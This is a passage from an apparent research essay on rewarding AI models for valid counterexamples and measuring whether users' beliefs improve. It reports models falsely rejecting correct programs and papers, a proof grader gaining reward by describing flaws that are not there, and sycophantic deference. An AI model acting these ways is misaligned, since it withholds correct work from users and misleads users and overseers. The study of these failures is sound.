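The slope of the expected score with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the model does best by reporting q = p. The model must also earn something for being right, or it could get full marks by proposing absurd counterexamples and reporting a probability of zero. After training, the developer decides how high q must be before the user sees the counterexample, and can change that limit without retraining. By contrast, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, a model trained with a fixed penalty generally needs retraining when there is a change in how harmful errors are.

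### Why training needs users who are right

The threshold works only if the assistant's estimate of p is about right, and p depends on how often users are wrong. Suppose an assistant cannot tell correct hypotheses from incorrect ones, but finds a valid counterexample half the time when one exists. If every hypothesis in training is wrong, 50 percent of its counterexamples are valid, and with c = 1 it averages zero reward by always offering one. If it does the same with real users and half of them are right, only 25 percent of its counterexamples will be valid, and it will lose an average of half a point per user.

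If every claim in training is false, abstaining is never the best answer, so an assistant that could tell true claims from false ones would gain nothing from doing so. Zouak and colleagues trained only on false conjectures, and their best model failed to recognise a third of the true theorems. Li and colleagues likewise trained only on faulty programs, so their results don't show what the model would do with a correct one.

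Correct hypotheses are easy to add when the developer controls the problems. The developer can include the original theorems with the altered ones and correct programs with faulty ones, or make the user's hypothesis the true rule in a number puzzle. But the correct cases must resemble the incorrect ones. If only the users who are right sound confident, the assistant can learn to judge the tone and ignore the hypothesis. And if 95 percent of users in the training set were right, an assistant that usually fails to find a counterexample would learn to abstain almost automatically.

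The developer could also pay a bonus b for abstaining when the user is right. If the chance of that is s, abstention earns bs on average, and the assistant should offer a counterexample only when

$$p > \frac{c+bs}{1+c}.$$

With c = 1, b = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the threshold rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. The bonus makes a correct abstention worth more than a missed counterexample, but to award it the developer must know that no counterexample exists. Testing cases one at a time usually cannot establish this, so the developer needs a proof or a problem built so that the answer is known.

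### Critics that invent faults

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when asked for an explanation and a fix. Since a counterexample is a kind of explanation, a developer might conclude that asking for counterexamples also leads to more false objections.

A replication found a much smaller effect. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six newer models review short programs. The models wrongly rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9 percent when also asked to explain and fix any fault. The original results averaged 60.7 percent when the explanation and fix were required.

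Part of the difference came from errors in the correctness labels. The original study's code for one set of problems defined the tests but never ran them. Even after Farrag had checked the labels, further counterexamples exposed faults in 79 programs that had been labeled correct. Models that rejected those programs were right, but a reward based on the old labels would have penalized them.

A false-alarm rate of 5.9 percent is still a problem when most work is correct. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, the reviewers would reject nearly all 10 and about five of the 90 correct ones, so roughly a third of their objections would be false. Farrag also cites a study in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs and wrongly rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. So developers can't assume that a new model has a low false-alarm rate.

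False objections are more common on some subjects than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers read clean copies of scientific papers. A panel judged 3 percent of the leading systems' general comments to be clearly false, but 30 percent of their mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67 percent of their mathematical objections to machine-learning papers. Readers who don't know the mathematics would find these objections the hardest to dismiss.

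A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. The model could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and describing a flaw that wasn't there, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the described flaws existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the first model's reward by the second model's rating. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss in scoring accuracy, although the second model supplied those quality ratings itself. Rewarding an assistant whenever it says "your rule is wrong" to a user whose rule is wrong, without checking the counterexample it gives, would be a similar mistake.

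### Rewarding the user's final belief

An assistant rewarded for valid counterexamples and correct abstentions may still not give the user what she needs. In the invented even-number example, 2-8-14 earns a full point because it is a valid counterexample to "rising by 2", but it leaves the user nearly certain of another wrong rule. A reward based on the accuracy of her final belief would score 14-2-8 higher. It could also reward a random true example, or a contrast such as 6-4-2, which refutes nothing.

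*ReCrit* (2026) offers a way to score changes of belief. It describes training a model to respond to criticism of its own answers, with a reward that depends on whether the answer was right before and after. Its default weights could apply equally to a user:

| Belief before | Belief after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1.0 |
| right | wrong | −1.0 |
| right | right | 0.6 |
| wrong | wrong | −0.1 |

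Suppose an objection would correct a user who is wrong but mislead one who is right. Raising it gains the assistant 1.1 points if she is wrong and loses it 1.6 if she is right, so the assistant should raise it only when at least 59 percent sure that she is wrong. The threshold would be 50 percent if the reward depended only on whether her final belief was right, so these weights protect correct beliefs a little more.

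Training on the final result alone has caused problems in critics that advised other models rather than people. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that such critics became either too cautious, encouraging the other model to keep its answer, or too aggressive, turning right answers into wrong ones. Its remedy was to train the critic first to tell right answers from wrong ones, then to give helpful advice. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which studies critics of computer-generated web pages, also found that rewarding both accurate judgement and helpfulness worked better than rewarding either alone.

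A user may also improve for reasons unrelated to the counterexample. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that judging critiques by whether the revised answer is right lets through vague or irrelevant ones, because the model being critiqued might have corrected itself anyway. The training it describes therefore checks separately that the critique is relevant. To tell whether a counterexample helped a person, a developer would need to know what similar users come to believe without the assistant's help.

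An assistant rewarded for improving a person's final belief can do so most easily by telling her the answer, even if she learns nothing about testing ideas. This reward also requires her honest opinion before and after the conversation, which is harder to collect than a verdict on a triple. It can use a checker's verdicts but cannot replace them, because scoring a belief as correct requires knowing the true rule.

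For problems with a checker, the third target is therefore the most practical basis for training. It needs no data from users, and the trials of abstention rewards show that it can work and how it fails. A developer who can measure beliefs could add the fourth target as a smaller part of the score, to favour the valid counterexamples that help people most.

### Questions with no checker

To reward counterexamples on questions such as whether coffee causes a user's headaches, a developer has to replace the checker with something weaker.

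*Expert labels* are the most obvious substitute. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score proofs, then used the scores to train a model to grade more proofs. Experts are expensive, so they can label only a small share of what a model produces, and they can miss errors that the rest of their field also misses. Labeling only the conclusion also lets through invented reasons, as happened with the grading model. Experts would have to judge both whether a proposed counterexample is real and whether it contradicts the user's claim.

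A developer could instead reward only counterexamples with a cited source. This makes it harder to invent a case, but a real source may not support the claim. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which models write and criticise proofs of open mathematical problems. One critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim the cited references did not prove, and human referees later rejected the proof. In everyday questions, the source may be accurate but irrelevant. For example, a trial in which coffee relieved some people's headaches would not refute a user's belief that coffee causes hers.

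*Model judges* are cheap enough to score every reply, but they sometimes accept bad answers and reject good ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that they sometimes mark bluffs as correct. In *ProofCouncil*, a critic rejected one proof at every stage, although human referees found it correct and asked only for minor revisions. On another problem, a critic that had followed the work from the start approved incomplete versions seven times, while critics that hadn't followed it rejected all of them. A judge that hasn't seen the assistant's conversation with the user may therefore be safer.

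A second model can sometimes help the judge by arguing against the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed solution before a weaker model judged it. On three of five pairs of models, the critic led judges to approve wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. It made no difference on the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judges tended to repeat the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic problems so that they could verify the results, and it is uncertain whether the method works as well on questions that nobody can verify.

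The developer can make judging easier by requiring each critique to include something specific to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a protocol in which a critique counts only if it comes with enough evidence for a judge of limited ability to confirm it. A counterexample, a contradiction between two statements, or an ambiguity in the question qualifies. Under this rule, an assistant reviewing a business plan could get credit for showing that the plan assumes 500 customers a day in a shop that holds ten, but not for saying that similar firms often fail. The rule would reduce the number of invented warnings, but it would also exclude some useful ones, because some real weaknesses are difficult to demonstrate.

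For some questions, the assistant can suggest a test and leave the result to decide the answer. The user with headaches, for example, could try two weeks without coffee. A judge can assess whether her hypothesis and its main rival predict different results for those weeks, even without knowing which is true. Rewarding such suggestions would not give her an immediate counterexample, but it would avoid rewarding the assistant for inventing one.

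## Testing whether the assistant helps its users

A high score in training shows that a model has learned to earn its reward, but not that its users end up with better beliefs. To test that, researchers have to give the assistant to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups' beliefs. Batista and Griffiths did part of this, but they used a single hidden rule, had no group without an assistant, and never tested false verdicts.

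### The experiment the proposal needs

A fuller experiment would assign people at random to five groups:

| Group | What the participant gets |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples | a case that refutes her current hypothesis, or a statement that the assistant found none |
| Random true examples | a random triple that fits the hidden rule |
| Separating examples | a case chosen to distinguish between the likeliest rules |
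| Default assistant | whatever an ordinary assistant chooses to show her |
| No assistant | verdicts on her own triples only |

To find a separating example, the assistant lists rules that fit the evidence so far and picks a case that fits some of them but not others. For a user who believes "increasing by 2", it might pick 6-4-2. If the hidden rule is "increasing", the verdict is "does not fit", which eliminates "three even numbers" but not the user's belief.

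Everyone should get the same amount of evidence. In each round, the assistant could show one case and the participant could propose another, while participants without an assistant would propose two. Four rounds would give everyone eight verdicts, about as many as Wason's most successful participants had.

The experiment also has to vary how H and T are related. A program could do this by choosing the hidden rule after each participant types a first guess. This would be better than giving people a hypothesis, because they probably give up a borrowed idea more easily than their own. If a participant guesses "increasing by 2", the program picks one of four rules at random: "increasing" (the guess is too narrow), "consecutive even numbers" (too broad), "three even numbers" (the two overlap) or "increasing by 2" (the guess is right). The triple 2-4-6 fits all four.

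Which group does best may well depend on the rule. Random true examples did best when the chatbots' rule was "all even". But if the rule is "consecutive even numbers", every true example fits "increasing by 2", and a user who guesses that can discover her mistake only by noticing that odd numbers never appear. An assistant can refute her guess at once by showing her 1-3-5 and telling her that it does not fit the rule.

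Half of the people with an assistant should get true verdicts. For the other half, the program could change every second surprising verdict to the one the user expects, as an assistant trained on approval might. People who start with the right rule get no surprising verdicts unless they change their minds, so a test with only such users could not distinguish a flattering assistant from an honest one.

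### What to measure

The first measure is the *discovery rate*, but it misses partial progress, as it did in the chatbot experiment. Asking participants to sort 20 new triples into those that fit the rule and those that don't would show how close they came to discovering it.

Participants' confidence should match their accuracy. Researchers can score each participant's confidence in her final rule with the formula that Che and colleagues suggest for models, 1 − (Y − q)², where q is her confidence and Y is 1 if the rule is right and 0 if it is wrong. A participant who is 90 percent sure of a wrong rule scores 0.19, and one who is 30 percent sure scores 0.91. Because a participant who doubts everything scores well whenever she is wrong, this score can't replace the discovery rate.

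A test should report separately the share of people who drop a correct hypothesis. Suppose an assistant corrects six more of every 100 users who are wrong, but misleads ten of every 100 who are right. It helps more users than it misleads only if over 62.5 percent of its users are wrong. A single average would hide this threshold from the developer, who may know better than the researchers how often users are right.

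To find out whether people learned anything about testing ideas, researchers should give them a new puzzle without the assistant, once straight away and again a week later.

Participants should also be free to answer that they don't know. In two studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice suspended judgement at rates of 0.36 and 0.44, but just being able to ask an AI nearly eliminated this. Access to AI advice had the same effect in a further study, where paying people for accuracy did not significantly increase their willingness to suspend judgement. One reason to include a group without an assistant is that researchers can't otherwise see this effect.

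User ratings are worth collecting, but researchers should never average them with the other measures, because higher ratings could then hide a drop in how often users discover the rule. Ratings of trust also do not show whom an assistant will sway. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that neither general trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who reversed a moral judgement after reading a model's counterargument.

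### How many people it takes

Suppose that two groups have true discovery rates p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. The sums below are an illustration and do not come from any study, though the first two rows use discovery rates from the chatbot experiment.

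| Comparison | Rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| counterexamples and random examples | 14.1% and 29.5% | 112 |
| confirming examples and counterexamples | 8.4% and 14.1% | about 480 |
| correct hypotheses dropped (invented rates) | 5% and 10% | about 435 |

The chatbot experiment had roughly 100 people per group. If counterexamples beat confirming examples by 5.7 percentage points, a two-sided test in an experiment of that size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. The experiment found no reliable difference, but this is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

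Testing four kinds of assistant, each with true and with altered verdicts, plus a group with no assistant, takes nine groups. If everyone plays four puzzles in random order, one for each relation between H and T, 480 people per group makes 4,320 in total. This is feasible, since online experiments have already had nearly 4,000 participants. Researchers should decide beforehand which comparisons matter most. Five groups make ten pairs, and lowering the significance level to 0.5 percent to allow for testing all ten raises the 112 in the table to about 190.

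### Telling a justified change of mind from deference

An assistant that changes its answer after hearing a user's opinion may be flattering her, or it may be treating her opinion as evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate these possibilities by asking a model for the same probability three times. One version of the question mentions no opinion, another gives the opinion of some named person, and another presents that opinion as the user's own. The measure of deference is the extra shift that occurs when the opinion becomes the user's:

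$$\log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{other}}}{1-p_{\text{other}}}.$$

Suppose a model estimates that a negotiation has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. The estimate rises to 60 percent if Anna expects success and to 80 percent if the user does. The corresponding odds are 1, 1.5 and 4, so the measure is log(4/1.5), or about 0.98. It would be zero if both opinions had the same effect on the estimate.

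The control, a comparison with another person's opinion, makes a large difference. For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, stating the user's opinion shifted the log odds by 0.40, but only 0.08 of this depended on the opinion being the user's. Without the control, the model would have looked about five times as deferential as it was by this measure. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model, the shift was 1.16, and nearly all of it depended on the opinion being the user's.

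Atwell and colleagues also check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. If a model gives an outcome a 40 percent chance, and estimates that some evidence is three times as likely if the outcome happens as if it doesn't, then by Bayes' theorem its estimate should be 67 percent once it is given the evidence. If its estimate is 90 percent when the user favours that outcome, the increase is larger than its other estimates justify. Researchers can make this check without knowing the right answer, so it would work in the case of the user with headaches.

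The user's opinion did not always make models less consistent. GPT-4o mini's average error barely changed, but it rose by 0.097 where the model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence and fell by 0.104 where it had reacted too weakly. A consistent model can still be wrong, and a user's opinion sometimes deserves more weight than Anna's, especially when it is about the user's own headaches.

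A similar comparison would work for people. An assistant could tell one group of participants only "I think your rule is wrong" and show another group the triple 2-4-7 and whether it fits the rule. If the first group gives up its hypotheses as readily as the second, its members are deferring to the assistant.

An assistant can contradict its users too much. *Pander Score* (2026) measures deference as the slope of the model's expressed confidence against the user's. If a model sounds 30 percent sure of a claim when the user seems 20 percent sure, and 54 percent sure when the user seems 80 percent sure, the slope is 24/60, or 0.4. A slope of zero means the user's stance doesn't affect the model's expressed confidence. An assistant trained only to object could have a negative slope, because it would argue against whichever side the user took.

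An assistant could also avoid sycophancy by ignoring everyone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models questions and a suggested answer that contradicted their own. Half of the suggestions were correct. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78 percent of the time. When it came from a more credible source, the rates were only 27 percent for Opus 5 and 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Instructions to be less sycophantic also made models less willing to accept good sources. A test should therefore include users with sound objections as well as users who merely insist.

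In the same study, models followed a user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. Some apparent approval-seeking may therefore be a habit of believing whatever is in the conversation. Rewarding truth instead of approval might not remove that habit unless the training includes mistaken users.

### Considering the opposite and playing devil's advocate

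Experiments on social judgement give some support to prompting people to think against their own view. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) report two experiments on how people interpret new evidence on social issues and how they test impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, whether through explicit instructions or through materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later found that experts relied less on a suggested number when they first listed arguments against it.

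The technique did less well in a later trial on political bias. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared it with a control group and found little evidence that it made people less likely to seek out agreeable information. The technique also did not significantly reduce their tendency to judge new evidence by whether it suited them.

All of these methods make people produce the contrary thought themselves. An assistant that offers counterexamples is more like a devil's advocate, a group member assigned to argue against the majority. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that this works less well than real disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which four people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. The messages each person saw were scripted. In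 some groups one member sincerely favoured a high award, and in others that member made the same arguments at the experimenter's request.

People who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in favour of their own position. A second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested three devil's advocates, including one who was known to believe what she argued. Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more or better solutions to a management problem.

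Other experiments also favour real disagreement, but they suggest that a devil's advocate may still help. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Mixing people who preferred different options did more to prevent a one-sided search for information than appointing a devil's advocate. But Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they had both a devil's advocate and members who already disagreed.

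A dissenter can help a group even when wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave groups a problem they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option hardly ever solved it. Groups whose members preferred different options solved it significantly more often, even when all those options were wrong, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensely. This resembles the 2-4-6 experiment in which James's mistaken idea seemed to help people find the rule.

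If users see an assistant's objections as a role it plays with everyone, they may defend their hypothesis, as people did in response to Nemeth's devil's advocates. Experiments with AI systems suggest that this need not happen.

### When an AI system does the challenging

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI system that argued against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 American adults, these conversations substantially reduced belief. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not weaken the effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons also reduced belief. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments.

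This is encouraging for the use of counterexamples, since it suggests people respond to evidence even when they know the assistant is meant to contradict them. But the participants had all rated their theory at least 50 percent likely, and theories of this kind are nearly always false, so an assistant that objected to everything would have done well in this experiment.

An AI can argue as persuasively for a falsehood as against one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when arguing for it. With the ordinary GPT-4o, instructions to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points, while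 arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0. People evidently don't reliably reject false counterexamples, so a test of the assistant needs to include some false verdicts.

Participants trusted AI slightly more after either kind of conversation, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale when the unrestricted model argued against the theory and 0.52 when it argued for it. They also found the model that argued against the theory more adversarial and its arguments weaker. Challenging people had a clearer drawback in politics. The disagreeable chatbots in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain, but were also the ones people saw as biased.

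Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. A test using only questions the model got wrong would have made the arguments look much more useful.

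BIT, a company that studies behaviour, ran the largest trial that included a group without AI. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions designed to bring out common biases. One group had no AI, one could click for AI advice, one saw the advice by default, and one had an assistant that encouraged reflection without giving answers.

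Advice shown by default reduced several biases. One question asked whether people would keep a hotel room they had booked for a meeting or move to a better room that was free. Without AI, people who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the room than people who had paid $30. With advice, the gap was 16 points. In another, one bad result pushed people towards a taxi route that was worse on average, and advice reduced this effect from 32 points to 10. But advice made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive. The reflective assistant did not significantly reduce the effect of money already spent.

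The researchers then took the AI away and asked two new questions about decoys and money already spent. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. People apparently benefited from the advice without learning to spot the bias, although their training with the assistant lasted only a few minutes.

Uneven dropout makes these results harder to interpret. Of the people without AI, 94 percent finished, compared with 70 percent of those who saw advice by default and 65 percent of those with the reflective assistant, whose sessions took longer. The people who stayed may already have been more patient. An experiment on counterexamples should make all sessions the same length and follow up with everyone who starts.

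Challenge can also make people work harder without a measurable gain in the result. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. One group faced an AI that raised objections on behalf of residents and officials, another read instructions for thinking up such objections, and a third only reflected on their work. The first two groups reconsidered more and improved their proposals in more places than the third. The AI group also generated and discarded more ideas than the group with instructions. But these are counts and self-reports, so the finished designs may not have been better. Since written instructions produced part of the effect, a developer should also compare the assistant with a page of advice, such as the training in opposites.

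*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) measured decision quality in an experiment with 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more of what they knew, but the groups did not choose significantly better. The facilitator encouraged people to speak and did not contradict them, so the experiment provides little evidence about counterexamples. It does show why a developer shouldn't accept livelier discussion as proof of better decisions.

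### Warning signs

Some of these problems would be invisible in the assistant's training score, and several would look like success in its ratings.

| Warning sign | Measure that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Users drop hypotheses that were right | share of initially correct users who end up wrong |
| Users swap one wrong rule for another | discovery rate, compared with the share who dropped their first hypothesis |
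| The assistant helps only when hypotheses are too narrow | discovery rate for each relation between H and T |
| Users become surer without becoming more accurate | score that compares confidence with correctness |
| Users give way to objections that have no support | hypotheses dropped after a bare remark, compared with a real counterexample |
| The assistant argues against whatever the user believes | negative slope of its confidence against the user's |
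| The assistant resists good evidence as well as flattery | share of well-supported corrections it accepts |
| Users do no better on their own | discovery rate on a new puzzle without the assistant |
| Users like the assistant more but discover no more | ratings and discovery rates, reported separately for each group |
| Frustrated users leave before the end | share of each group that finishes |
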